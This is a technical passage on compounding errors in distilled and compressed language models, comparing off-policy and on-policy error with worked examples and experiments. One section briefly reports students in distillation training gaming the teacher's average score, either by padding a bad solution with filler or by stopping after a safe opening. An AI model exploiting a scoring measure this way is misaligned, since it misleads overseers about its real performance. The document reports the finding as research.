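On-policy distillation does the same thing during training. For instance, in *JustOPD*, Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model score text written by a 7-billion-parameter student. Comparing the two models' probabilities for the entire vocabulary at every position takes a lot of computation, so they compared only the probabilities of the token the student had drawn, which added noise. They also trained on only the 25% of positions where the teacher was most uncertain. A tester who scores only some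 positions to save computation should choose them at random, since errors may be unusual where the teacher is most uncertain.

The extra computation is one reason developers avoid training on text the student generates. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) used existing text partly because generating new text would have added substantial computation to every training step. A test takes much less computation because it needs only one sample of text.

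The tester should also compare outcomes, because failures such as the loops that Yu and colleagues found can occur even when the per-step error is low. If a surrogate fails in a fraction f of its runs, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − f)ⁿ. For f = 0.01 and n = 300, this is 0.049. So 300 runs without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. One failure in 300 runs raises this upper bound to about 1.6%. To show at the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. To show that it is below one in a million, the tester needs about 3 million.

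Unlike the numbers for importance weighting, these do not depend on response length. But the test runs must be as long as those in actual use and start from similar prompts, and the tester must be able to recognise a failure. Comparing two success rates takes more data than ruling out a common failure. If the system and surrogate each solve about 80% of a separately drawn set of 1,000 problems, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 3.5 percentage points. Giving both models the same problems usually narrows this margin.

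For some systems, nobody can query the new prefixes. A company can hire people to respond in place of the recorded customers, but they may behave differently. If a provider has retired a model, only its past outputs may remain. If those outputs include the probability of each token, the tester can still use importance weighting for a surrogate that stays close to the original. If a log of conversations or drives contains no probabilities, it allows only replay, though the tester can still run the surrogate and compare its rate of visible failures with the rate in the log.

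### Naming the sequences in a guarantee

Coverage also matters for algorithms that build a surrogate by querying the system, because they choose their own prefixes. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) address this in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, a follow-up to their experiments on low-rank tables of logits. Their algorithm builds a surrogate by querying a language model and, unlike LinGen, then generates text without the model. If a low-rank table approximates the model's logits well enough, the total variation distance between the model's and the surrogate's distributions over whole texts is provably small.

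The difficulty was to specify which sequences the table has to be accurate on. Being accurate on the model's typical text would not be enough if the algorithm queried improbable sequences. An earlier algorithm for a related class of models had this problem, because it could choose each token with more than twice the probability the model gives it. Over 100 tokens, a factor of 2 per token makes a sequence about 10³⁰ times as likely to appear in the queries as in the model's text.

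The theorem requires a small average error on spliced sequences. Requiring accuracy on every possible sequence would also solve the problem, but real models are unlikely to meet that condition and nobody could check it. Each spliced sequence consists of the beginning of one text from the model, a uniformly random token, and a middle section from a second, independent text. For example, "I took a long walk home" and "She sold the old car yesterday" could give "I took a purple car". The error is measured on the logit of another randomly chosen token.

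Golowich and colleagues prove that each of the algorithm's queries joins pieces of sampled texts in the same way as these sequences, except that the algorithm may choose the two extra tokens itself. The random rule picks any particular pair of tokens with probability 1/V², where V is the vocabulary size, so the algorithm's choice can raise the average error by a factor of at most V², however long the text is. A further allowance for the number of queries is polynomial in the length, so the exponential factor does not appear.

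The surrogate must also be accurate when it generates its own text. To achieve this, the algorithm repeatedly draws new texts from the model and checks the surrogate's predictions along them. When a prediction fails, the algorithm adds the continuation responsible to the fitting set, and the low rank limits how often this can happen. Once the checks pass, the per-step total variation is small on text drawn from the model, and its sum over the steps bounds the total variation between the two distributions over whole texts.

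Golowich and colleagues then measured the error that the theorem requires to be small, using OLMo2-1b, a model with about a billion parameters. They used 4,000 histories and 4,000 futures of up to 20 tokens, sampled as the theorem specifies rather than cut from Wikipedia. The error fell roughly as d^(−0.1) for a table of rank d, so a tenfold increase in rank reduced it by about a fifth. The theorem requires an error below about d^(−9.5), a limit that falls by a factor of about 3 billion for the same increase. The guarantee therefore does not yet apply to real models at the accuracy measured. Golowich and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could remove the dependence on rank.

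## When the off-policy estimate is too low and when it is too high

Coverage limits how far apart the off-policy and on-policy errors can be, but it doesn't determine which is larger. That depends on whether the surrogate predicts badly on the prefixes that become more common in use.

### The covariance identity

As before, prefix h has probability r(h) in the test and q(h) in the surrogate's own text, w(h) is the ratio q(h)/r(h), and d(h) is the per-step error. Some prefixes may occur in use but never in the test. Let m be their total probability in use and d_new the average error on them. The on-policy error is then

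$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[d]=\mathbb{E}_{r}[w\,d]+m\,d_{\text{new}}.$$

The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. The average of w over the test is 1 − m, because the prefixes in the test make up that share of the surrogate's text. Substituting this and subtracting the off-policy error from both sides gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[d]-\mathbb{E}_{r}[d]=\mathrm{Cov}_{r}(w,d)+m\left(d_{\text{new}}-\mathbb{E}_{r}[d]\right).$$

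If prefixes that are more common in use tend to have larger errors, the covariance is positive and the off-policy estimate is too low, unless the last term cancels the difference. If they tend to have smaller errors, the covariance is negative and the estimate is too high. The last term is positive if the unseen prefixes are harder than the average test prefix, and negative if they are easier.

Suppose a surrogate has an error of 0.01 in easy contexts and 0.2 in hard ones. If 90% of the test contexts are easy and 10% are hard, the off-policy error is 0.029.

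| Contexts in use (easy/hard) | w, easy | w, hard | Covariance | On-policy error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.56 | 5 | +0.076 | 0.105 |
| 90/10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.029 |
| 99/1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | −0.017 | 0.012 |

The surrogate is the same in every row, but the test figure is less than a third of the true error in the first row and more than twice the true error in the last.

The stuck and returning surrogates from the AAAA example differ only in the last term. After 100 steps, both have zero covariance and an m of 0.63. The last term makes the stuck surrogate's on-policy error 0.63 higher than the off-policy error, and the returning surrogate's on-policy error 0.006 lower.

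### Leaving the path and returning to it

Most real models probably fall somewhere between these two extremes. Suppose the surrogate's predictions depend only on the last token. After an A it writes B with probability 0.01, as before, and after a B it writes A with probability b. The system still always writes A. If x_t is the chance that token t is a B, then

$$x_{t+1}=0.01\,(1-x_t)+(1-b)\,x_t.$$

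In the long run, departures and returns balance, so 0.01(1 − x) = bx and x = 0.01/(0.01 + b). With b = 0.5 this is 0.0196. The surrogate stays on the path for 100 tokens on average and then off it for 2, so it is off the path about 2% of the time. This share levels off within about ten tokens and does not grow with length after that. The stuck surrogate never returns, so its share tends to 1.

Because the system never writes B, x_t is also the on-policy total variation at step t. The off-policy value is 0.01 in every row of the table.

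| Chance of returning, b | On-policy error at token 100 | At token 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.99996 |
| 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| 0.5 | 0.0196 | 0.0196 |
| 0.99 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 1 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |

The off-policy estimate is too low whenever a mistake is more likely after another mistake than after a correct token (b < 0.99). As with the stuck and returning surrogates, a test on the system's own text gives no information about b.

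### Must accuracy fall exponentially with length?

Yann LeCun has argued since 2023 that compounding errors doom autoregressive language models. His lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024) define e as the probability that any token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, and LeCun adds that this is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

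Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that this probability halves about every 70 tokens if e is 1%, and about every 700 if e is 0.1%. Miranda accepts the algebra but points out that it assumes a constant error rate, independent errors and no recovery. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports that LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. The version of the slide in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* states this assumption next to the formula.

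In the leave-and-return model, the argument is right that the chance of writing a text without a single B falls exponentially with length, whatever b is. But it is wrong about the chance that the last token is an A, which is about 0.98 at any length when b = 0.5. So the formula suits exact copying, but not a calculation in which the model can write a wrong intermediate result, correct it and still finish with the right answer. A commenter on the online post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* also objected that a model can correct an earlier mistake as it reasons, so the probability of error can go down as well as up.

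An outside check can make recovery more likely. Miranda's example is the proof checker Lean, which rejects an invalid step so the program can try another. Miranda proposes taking success rates at different lengths and fitting both the exponential formula and a two-state model with recovery, to see which describes real systems better.

The error rate may also vary from token to token. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors concentrate on a small number of key tokens. If 10 tokens in a 1,000-token answer each have a 1% chance of error and the rest have none, the answer is correct about 90% of the time. The paper bases its argument on combined findings from other research, which is weaker evidence than measuring the error rate token by token.

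Errors can also cluster on certain prompts. If half of the prompts have no errors and the other half have a per-token error rate of 2%, the average is still 1%, but half of the 1,000-token answers will be correct.

The discussion under *Contra LeCun* also contains a different argument for decay, about the probability of the whole text. In the long run, the system assigns the surrogate's text an average log probability per token of −(KL(q‖p) + H(q)), where H is entropy, compared with −H(p) for its own text. The surrogate's text can therefore be more probable than the system's own, although the commenter claimed that it must always be less probable, by a factor that grows exponentially with length. For example, if the system writes "long" 90% of the time and "walk" 10%, its own text has an average log probability of −0.325 nats per token. Text from a surrogate that always writes "long" is more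 probable under the system, at −0.105 nats per token.

Even when the surrogate's text becomes improbable, the difference may be harmless, such as writing "big" instead of "large". Someone replying in the same discussion similarly argued that good next-token predictions matter more than reproducing the same long sequence.

### Two experiments that seemed to disagree

How well real language models recover is an empirical question, and researchers disagreed about it between 2019 and 2022.

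He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, thought the problem was overrated. For their most direct test, they used a 16-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia as the system and trained a 4-layer surrogate on text sampled from it. The surrogate was a poor copy, with a perplexity of 84 on real articles, compared with 24 for the system. They divided the surrogate's average error on its own prefixes by its average error on the system's prefixes. A ratio above 1 means the off-policy estimate is too low.

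| Tokens in the prefix | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation, surrogate's own prefixes | 1.005 | 1.010 | 1.001 | 1.002 | 1.002 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence, surrogate's own prefixes | 1.019 | 1.027 | 1.013 | 1.013 | 1.011 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence, shuffled prefixes | 1.885 | 1.886 | 1.869 | 1.869 | 1.886 |

Jensen–Shannon divergence is a symmetric version of KL divergence with an upper limit. The error on the surrogate's own prefixes was at most 3% higher and did not grow with length, and prefixes of 80 and 100 tokens gave similar results. The last row is a control that uses the system's text with the words in random order. It shows that the ratio does rise when the prefixes are bad enough.

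He and colleagues also tested recovery directly. They gave the surrogate a shuffled prefix, let it continue, and then measured the error. The longer the continuation, the smaller the excess error. They called this self-recovery, and it corresponds to b > 0 in the leave-and-return model.

Human readers found little difference either. They rated 20-token continuations of real and model-written prefixes on a scale from 0 to 5. Continuations of real prefixes scored 0.02 to 0.04 higher for quality and 0.11 to 0.13 higher for consistency with the context, and neither gap clearly grew with the length of the prefix.

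He and his colleagues argued that ratios should be small after ordinary training. In their two-word example, the surrogate's total variation from the system is 0.4 after A and 0 after B. The system starts with A half the time and the surrogate 90% of the time, so the off-policy error is 0.2 and the on-policy error is 0.36, a ratio of 1.8. They argued that training is unlikely to produce such a surrogate, because if it predicts well after B, then B was probably common in the training text, and the surrogate should have learned to write it often. In terms of the identity, training tends to keep the covariance low. But the argument doesn't cover prefixes that are missing from the training text, which is where the stuck surrogate fails.

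The ratio can also fall below 1, as it mostly did for ScratchGAN, a model trained to produce text that a second network cannot distinguish from real text. ScratchGAN's overall quality was still worse than that of ordinarily trained models, so a low ratio is not evidence of a good copy. A model that ignores its prefix completely would pass the test used by He and colleagues, as they point out.

Arora and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2022 with the GPT-2 experiment described earlier. They also reported how much on-policy error exceeds off-policy error under different decoding methods.

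| Decoding method | Excess error | Four-token sequences that were repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search (keeps the five best partial texts) | 70% | 81% |
| Greedy | 61% | 90% |
| Sampling from the top 94% of probability | 49% | 22% |
| Ordinary sampling | 39% | 19% |
| Sampling from the 100 likeliest tokens | 35% | 17% |
| Sampling at temperature 1.2 (flatter probabilities) | 25% | 16% |

The two models and the off-policy error are the same in every row, so all of the variation comes from the prefixes each method produces. The error compares the two models' ordinary predictions and leaves out how sampling at temperature 1.2 changes the choice of each token, so the table doesn't show that text sampled at that temperature is closest to the system's.

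Arora and colleagues also argued that perplexity does not capture the accumulation of errors. They calculated the logarithm of perplexity up to each length and found that its correlation with the average error up to the same length was 0.9997 off-policy and 0.40 on-policy. The high off-policy correlation is expected because log loss and forward KL are closely related. The low on-policy correlation shows that perplexity was a poor guide to how this model's error grew. But it was calculated across lengths for one model, so it does not show that picking the model with the lowest perplexity would be a bad choice.

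The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Arora and colleagues found nearly quadratic growth, but it was small. With ordinary sampling, the on-policy error was 1.39 times the off-policy error, while the T²ε limit would allow it to be 512 times as large. This excess grew roughly in proportion to length, which implies an excess of about 8% at 100 tokens, where He and colleagues had stopped.

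That is still more than the 1–3% that He and colleagues found, and other differences may explain the rest. Their surrogate had learned from the system's own text, but nobody had trained the original GPT-2 to copy the fine-tuned version. Arora and colleagues measured forward KL, which a few very bad prefixes can raise a lot.

A later paper, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), found that models make more mistakes when their context contains their own earlier ones. Showing a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model only the most recent turns significantly improved its performance and let it continue the task for longer, but this fix works only if the task does not depend on older turns. Prompting models to check their own work did not completely remove the effect.

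Training experiments also suggest that the gap between teacher-written and student-written prefixes matters more for longer texts. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) compared distillation runs that differed only in whether the teacher or the student wrote the prefixes. Student prefixes raised accuracy by 1.80 percentage points on average, and by 3.55 points after training on 4,096-token sequences.

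### When the system agrees with a bad text

The on-policy error, treated so far as the correct value for an off-policy test to estimate, can be close to zero even when the surrogate is plainly failing. In the clearest case, a student studied by Yu and colleagues agreed almost perfectly with its teacher while repeating one sentence. They call this "degenerate agreement".

The student, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, was learning to solve maths problems from a teacher with 8 billion. One solution repeated "I hope it is correct" 149 times.

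To test whether repetition causes the agreement, Yu and colleagues took the repeating unit from each natural loop and built prefixes that repeated it different numbers of times. They compared the two models' predictions on the same following tokens. Sixteen repetitions cut the KL divergence 63-fold and made the teacher more certain of what came next. Because only the number of copies changed, this is good evidence that the repetition caused the agreement.

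The teacher also continued most loops when it took over from the student 200 tokens after the loop began and wrote the next 256 tokens. Yu and colleagues counted a loop as continued if at least 80% of the eight-token sequences in the teacher's text already appeared in the last part of the student's. In most of the continued loops, all of these sequences did.

In this test, the teacher was given a prefix that was already well into the loop. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) describes examples in which the teacher took over earlier, immediately found the student's mistake and reached the correct answer. The teacher could also loop if it took over after the student had repeated the faulty reasoning several times. The disagreement between the two models is therefore easiest to see around the point where the loop begins.

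### How a long loop hides the cost of entering it

Averaging over tokens gives that point very little weight. Suppose the first 500 tokens of a response have a total KL of 50 nats, and the student then enters a loop where each token adds 0.0004 nats, the median Yu and colleagues measured.

| Response length | Total KL | Average per token |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50.0 | 0.100 |
| 1,000 | 50.2 | 0.050 |
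| 5,000 | 51.8 | 0.010 |
| 20,000 | 57.8 | 0.003 |

The total rises slightly, but the average falls by a factor of 35. The median is even less informative, because it drops to 0.0004 once the loop makes up more than half of the response.

*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the same dilution for the average score the student receives in training. The student can reduce the penalty for a bad solution by adding filler after it. In the paper's experiments, responses became much longer and the average score rose while accuracy fell. The paper also reports the opposite failure, in which the student wrote a safe opening, such as restating the problem, and then stopped. The teacher gave high probability to these few tokens, so the average score was good although the problem was unsolved. A tester who adds up the KL should count the end-of-text token as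 a step, so that the total includes the divergence from stopping where the system would have continued.

In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, the student's accuracy on nine maths benchmarks was 6.9% after training, compared with 36.6% for the teacher. The average response grew from 13,465 to 22,395 tokens, and 65.5% of responses had no final answer in the required format. But for a more closely matched pair of 1.5-billion-parameter models, the same training method raised accuracy from 37.1% to 45.7%, and only 4.2% of responses lacked an answer.

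### The system is off its usual distribution too

On the surrogate's text, the system may have to predict from prefixes that it would almost never produce itself. If that text has fallen into a loop, repetition is the strongest pattern in the prefix, so the system predicts more of it. A surrogate that also continues the loop makes no error at that step, although it made one earlier by entering the loop.

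The average error can be misleading because it doesn't show whether a surrogate recovers from a mistake. Suppose the system starts with A and always repeats the previous token, so it writes only As. The surrogate does the same, except that after an A it writes B with probability 0.01. Once it has written a B, both models would continue with Bs. The off-policy error is 0.01 and the on-policy error averages only 0.001 over 1,000 tokens, but the surrogate's text ends in a run of Bs 99.996% of the time. The returning surrogate from the AAAA example writes a single B and then goes back to As, yet it has the same two error figures. The off-policy estimate is therefore ten times too high for both surrogates.

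Some training methods treat agreement between the student and teacher as a possible warning sign. *Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a method that stops generating a response when the reverse KL has stayed low for too long. On maths problems, this made the responses much shorter and improved the student's performance.

Two models can also agree because both make very uncertain predictions about the next token, as Piskorz and colleagues found in a student trained on medical reasoning. Forward KL is the cross-entropy between teacher and student minus the teacher's entropy, so it can be small when both terms are large. For instance, an almost uniform prediction over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has an entropy of about 10.8 nats. If the cross-entropy is only 0.01 nats higher, the KL is 0.01, even though text sampled from such predictions would be close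 to random tokens.

A tester could look for both problems by comparing the system's entropy on the surrogate's text with its entropy on text it generated itself. The entropy on the surrogate's text should be unusually low in loops and unusually high in near-random text. The calculation needs no extra runs if the tester already has the system's full predictions.

Ordinary wrong reasoning is harder to detect this way. *Correcting or Continuing?* trained a student only on maths problems it usually or sometimes failed, so many of its prefixes already contained a mistake. The KL on those prefixes kept falling during training, but accuracy on new problems fell in all eight configurations the paper counted. If accuracy were equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of all eight changes being in the same direction would be 0.0078.

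That figure probably overstates the evidence, because the five main comparisons use the same untrained student as their baseline. *Correcting or Continuing?* retested that student on just 30 problems, and the student's accuracy varied between 40.0% and 46.7%. Training with the same code did raise a weaker student's accuracy on easier problems from 43.6% to 48.2%, so a simple bug is unlikely to explain the result.

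*Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) explains why the direction of KL matters on prefixes that contain a mistake. A good teacher moves some probability from the natural continuation to a token that begins a correction, such as "Wait", but the student usually continues. Suppose the teacher gives "Wait" a probability of 0.3 and the continuation 0.7, while the student gives them 0.001 and 0.999. The reverse KL is only 0.35 nats, because the student hardly ever writes "Wait", while the forward KL is 1.46 nats. On text the surrogate generated, forward KL therefore better reveals a correction that the system would have made and the surrogate would not.

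## Experiments with compressed and distilled language models

Some compressed language models do well on given text but fail when they write long answers themselves, while others stay close to the original model for many thousands of tokens. The size of the error on given text explains only part of this difference.

### Equal errors, unequal answers

O'Neill and Reid tested compressed copies of a looped language model. Two of the copies had almost the same KL under teacher forcing, but one solved 52% of the GSM8K problems and the other 18%. Their scores on multiple-choice questions help show whether the switch from given to generated prefixes caused this gap, because on those questions a copy only assigns a probability to each listed answer and never reads its own output.

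| Version | Forward KL | GSM8K, model writes the solution | Multiple choice, no generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.794 | 0.646 |
| Across heads, 4× | 0.122 | 0.522 | 0.585 |
| Across heads, 5.33× | 0.123 | 0.180 | 0.576 |
| Across heads, 21.33× | 0.128 | 0.680 | 0.613 |
| Fewer bits per number, 4× | – | 0.702 | 0.645 |
| Fewer bits per number, 5.33× | – | 0.122 | 0.621 |

Increasing compression across heads from 4× to 5.33× lowers scores by 0.9 points on multiple choice and 34 points on GSM8K. With fewer bits per number, the drops are 2.4 and 58 points. Most of the damage therefore seems to arise while the model is generating, although maths problems may also be more sensitive for other reasons.

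Stronger compression isn't consistently worse either, since the 21.33× version did best of the three that compress across heads. O'Neill and Reid trained each version separately, so two training runs may have reached the same average error but behaved differently away from the given prefixes. According to their appendix, they scored the compressed versions on 100 problems, though the number of problems must have varied, because a score of 0.522 is impossible on exactly 100. A gap of 34 points is well beyond chance at that sample size.

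A second series of versions, which compress across loops, shows the same pattern at a much smaller error. When compression dropped from 2.67× to 2×, KL barely changed (0.0157 to 0.0155 nats), but accuracy on 200 GSM8K problems rose from 57.5% to 75%. At 1.6×, KL fell by more than half, to 0.0070 nats, but accuracy barely changed, at 75.5%.

The program that runs the copy may also affect how many problems it solves. In this series the 4× version had a KL of 0.016 and solved 59% of the problems, while the 4× version in O'Neill and Reid's main comparison had a higher KL, 0.059, but solved 80%. These were different checkpoints, and the series used an earlier decoding program. Teacher-forced KL doesn't depend on the decoding program, so it would not reveal a fault in it.

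### From KL to changed choices

Two copies with equal KL might also differ in how many of the original's decisions they change. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, counted "flips", the positions where the copy's most probable token differs from the original's. The study covers 802 altered copies of 19 open models, all tested under teacher forcing.

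The flip rate is close to the total variation. The ratio between them has a median of 1.05 and lies between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. For small errors, the flip rate grows roughly as the square root of KL, because a small change in the network's scores shifts the gap between the top two tokens in proportion, while KL grows with the square of that change. The multiplier on the square root ranges from 0.13 to 0.57 across models and texts, so an average KL of 0.01 nats can mean that 1.3% to 5.7% of the top choices change.

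Averaging the KL over tokens causes most of that spread. Suppose two copies both have an average KL of 0.01, but one has 0.01 at every token and the other has 0.1 at every tenth token and 0 elsewhere. The average square root of the KL is 0.1 for the first copy and 0.032 for the second, so the first should change about three times as many choices. Maths solutions resemble the second case, because most of their tokens are nearly certain and the divergence is concentrated in a few.

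KL is thus a poor way to compare copies across reports. Felicio looked at pairs from different models and texts whose flip rates differ by at least 10%. The copy with the lower KL had more flips in 10.8% of these pairs, and ranking by total variation gave the wrong order in 1.3%. With one model and one text, ranking by KL was wrong for only 0.2% of pairs. O'Neill and Reid's versions all came from one model and went through the same KL test, so unequal flip rates probably don't explain scores of 52% and 18%.

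The effect of flips on accuracy can differ far more than their frequency. Felicio compared two ways of deleting weights from a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, at the same KL of 0.10 nats on GSM8K text and nearly the same flip rate. Deleting the smallest weights lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while Wanda, which also considers the inputs each weight receives, raised it by 4.8 points. Felicio points out that statistics for single positions can't show how changed choices compound in free generation.

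Compounding doesn't matter in speculative decoding, because the large model keeps supplying the prefixes. There, total variation measured under teacher forcing predicted the share of draft tokens accepted under greedy decoding with an average error of 1.1–2.4%. The predictions were slightly too high for every pair of models because they treat disagreements as independent, while real disagreements cluster.

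### Low-bit models and long answers

Most models store each weight in 16 bits. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* reduces this to an average of 2.79 or 1.88 bits. After simple rounding, three Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters scored zero on every maths and programming test. Training them under teacher forcing on a fixed set of texts, with the 16-bit model as teacher, restored part of their ability.

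| Test | Original's typical response, tokens | Accuracy retained |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | none | 86% |
| GSM8K | 130 | 56% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 130 | 59% |
| MATH-500 | 410 | 27% |
| AMC23 (competition maths) | 3,200 | 16% |

The 86% overstates the recovery because guessing earns points on multiple choice. The rounded models that could solve no maths problems still scored about 35% on these tests, against 46–62% for the originals. If we count only accuracy above the rounded models' level, training recovered about 60% of the accuracy lost to rounding, much the same as on GSM8K and MBPP. So these results don't show that accuracy falls more on short generated answers than on answers with no generation. The drop on the two tests with the longest answers remains, though their problems are also harder.

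The generated text is more direct evidence. For the smallest model at 2.79 bits, the paper counts the responses that end in repetition and those that use up the token limit, using greedy decoding on 200 problems from each test.

| | Original | After teacher-forced training | After further on-policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500: ends in repetition | 12% | 70% | 17% |
| MATH-500: reaches the limit | 27% | 95% | 53% |
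| MATH-500: accuracy | 27.2% | 10.4% | 24.2% |
| GSM8K: ends in repetition | 2% | 30% | 2% |
| GSM8K: reaches the limit | 5% | 32% | 5% |
| GSM8K: accuracy | 41.6% | 32.8% | 43.1% |

The low-bit model ended its responses about as often as the original for the first few dozen tokens and diverged only after that, so a test of short continuations would have missed the problem. The paper attributes this to exposure bias, made worse by the rounding error in every prediction. The repetition is consistent with this explanation but doesn't show how much of the damage comes from unfamiliar prefixes and how much from the rounding itself.

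### Training on the copy's own text

If unfamiliar prefixes are the cause, training on them should help. The low-bit experiments train the student with on-policy distillation, using answers it generates with its low-bit weights. A program checks whether each final answer is correct or the code runs, and the update rewards success as well as lowering the reverse KL. Averaged over four models and both bit widths, accuracy rose from 35% to 70% of the original model's on MATH-500, and from 66% to 91% on HumanEval, a programming test.

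A control shows that extra training alone doesn't explain this gain. Some students started from the same checkpoints and trained for the same number of further steps on the teacher's solutions to the same problems. On-policy training did better in all 16 comparisons. The 1.7-billion-parameter model at 2.79 bits started at 20.6% accuracy on MATH-500 and reached 23.2% after training on teacher-written text and 45.6% after training on its own text. Doubling or tripling the amount of teacher-forced training in the maths phase added essentially nothing.

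The control can't separate the effect of the new prefixes from that of the rewards, because only the on-policy students received rewards. The smallest student also had a teacher nearly three times its size, which may explain why it beat its original on GSM8K. That makes it better at maths but not necessarily a closer copy of the original.

O'Neill and Reid made a cleaner change in this respect. Their second training stage uses no rewards and keeps forward KL as the main measure of error, but the compressed model now writes the training text. They tested the compressed model on 200 MATH-500 problems, with up to 2,048 tokens per answer. The original model scores 0.74 and gives no answer 2% of the time.

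| Compression | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | No answer before | No answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2× | 0.46 | 0.70 | 21% | 6% |
| 4× | 0.43 | 0.66 | 15% | 3% |
| 5.33× | 0.53 | 0.69 | 12% | 3% |
| 10.67× | 0.65 | 0.69 | 9% | 7% |
| 21.33× | 0.66 | 0.62 | 11% | 5% |

At 4×, accuracy rose by 23 points, while the share of missing answers fell by only 12 points. Even if every newly finished answer was correct, about half of the gain came from better reasoning in answers the model would have finished anyway.

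At 3.2× compression, they also grouped 300 responses from each model by length. Before the second stage, the compressed model's accuracy fell further below the original's as responses grew longer, and missing answers rose sharply in the longest group. After the second stage, the compressed model closely matched the original at every length. Some of the earlier pattern comes from grouping by length, because a response that loops will end up in the longest group.

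It is hard to explain why the heavily compressed versions did better than the lightly compressed ones before the second stage, or why another table in the paper gives a score of 0.72 at 3.2× when this one gives 0.46 before the repair and 0.70 after it. How much the repair improved the scores is therefore uncertain, though larger re-evaluations confirmed an improvement at low compression.

O'Neill and Reid interpret the lack of improvement at 21.33× as a sign that a memory this small has permanently lost information. With 200 problems, a change of four points could be due to chance, but their interpretation fits the model's inability to recall details, discussed below.

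The low-bit study controls for the amount of training but adds rewards. O'Neill and Reid use no rewards, but their second stage adds training. Since neither confound is present in both experiments, the source of the prefixes probably accounts for much of the repair in each.

### A copy that does not drift far

A small initial error often causes no visible harm. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh, 2026) found that across seven models, benchmark accuracy falls roughly in proportion to KL when the error is very small. It calls a copy "distribution-lossless" if its average total variation from the original is at most 0.01, which took 5 to 6 bits per weight. The stuck surrogate from the AAAA example would meet that standard. But error seems to do less harm in real quantized models, since Helcig and colleagues kept benchmark accuracy within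 the original's normal variation between runs with as few as 3.3 bits per weight.

The most thorough evidence for a copy that stays close comes from NVIDIA. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories*, describe SEED, a way to run "hybrid" language models more cheaply. Hybrid models combine ordinary attention layers with recurrent layers, which fold everything they have read into a state of fixed size. SEED makes two approximations:

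- All prompt tokens except the last skip the deepest layers. Small trained components write the memories that those layers would have written.
- The program stores each recurrent state in a compressed form and compresses it again every 16 or 32 tokens.

The original weights don't change, and every generated token still passes through all the layers.

Ma and colleagues applied SEED to five models with 30 to 320 billion parameters, one of them in two number formats, and gave each copy and its original the same eleven exams. The copy scored at least two standard errors below the original in three of the 66 comparisons, and chance alone would produce one or two such results. No copy scored more than 1.5 points below its original on any exam.

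Models with the same average score can get different questions right, so the researchers also checked individual questions on six of the exams. The copy and the original differed in whether they got a question right 7.4% of the time, compared with 7.3% for two runs of the original. The copies also didn't show any sign of the endless repetition seen in the low-bit models. In about 171,000 pairs of replies, the copies wrote 6% fewer tokens than the originals and hit the length limit 286 times, compared with 338 for the originals. These are free-running results, on replies that could in principle run to more than 200,000 tokens.

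### Errors in memory and errors in text

Repeated compression could still cause errors to build up in the recurrent state. Ma and colleagues prove a limit on this for a simplified case in which the exact and compressed states receive the same inputs. If each compression adds an error of at most ε, and old contents shrink by at least a factor g at every step, compressing every W steps gives a total error of at most

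$$\varepsilon\,(1+g^{W}+g^{2W}+\dots)=\frac{\varepsilon}{1-g^{W}}.$$

With g = 0.99 and W = 16, this is 6.7ε, however long the text. Old errors fade quickly enough to offset new ones, as in the stable control systems described earlier.

In a running model, the inputs also differ, because an error in one layer's state changes what later layers store. Ma and colleagues therefore measured forward KL over 16,384 tokens on four of the models. The KL per token grew by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.4 from the first 4,000 or so tokens to the last 4,000 or so, while the cumulative number of compressions quadrupled.

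The tokens in this experiment came from the original model's replies, so it is a long off-policy test. The copy carries forward its own memory but does not choose the text. The experiment shows that errors accumulate slowly inside the network when the text is the original's, but not what happens after the copy writes something different, which the exams test.

The compressed states alone cause a KL of 0.002–0.007 nats per token. NVIDIA's 4-bit releases, available for three of the models, have a KL 1.9 to 3.5 times as large. At 0.007 nats per token, Pinsker's bound becomes vacuous after 286 tokens, so it could not have guaranteed the exam results.

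SEED's small components first learn with teacher forcing. Most of the copies then go through an on-policy stage, in which the original and the copy answer the same prompts and the training compares their predictions on both sets of replies. This second stage changed each copy's teacher-forced KL on held-out web text by less than 0.0006 nats per token. For two copies, Ma and colleagues report the divergence on the copy's own replies, after subtracting the divergence measured when the original rescores its own text.

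| Copy | Own replies, before | Own replies, after | Web text, before | Web text, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, 4-bit | 0.0108 | 0.0099 | 0.0424 | 0.0423 |
| Kimi-Linear | 0.0026 | 0.0023 | 0.0051 | 0.0049 |

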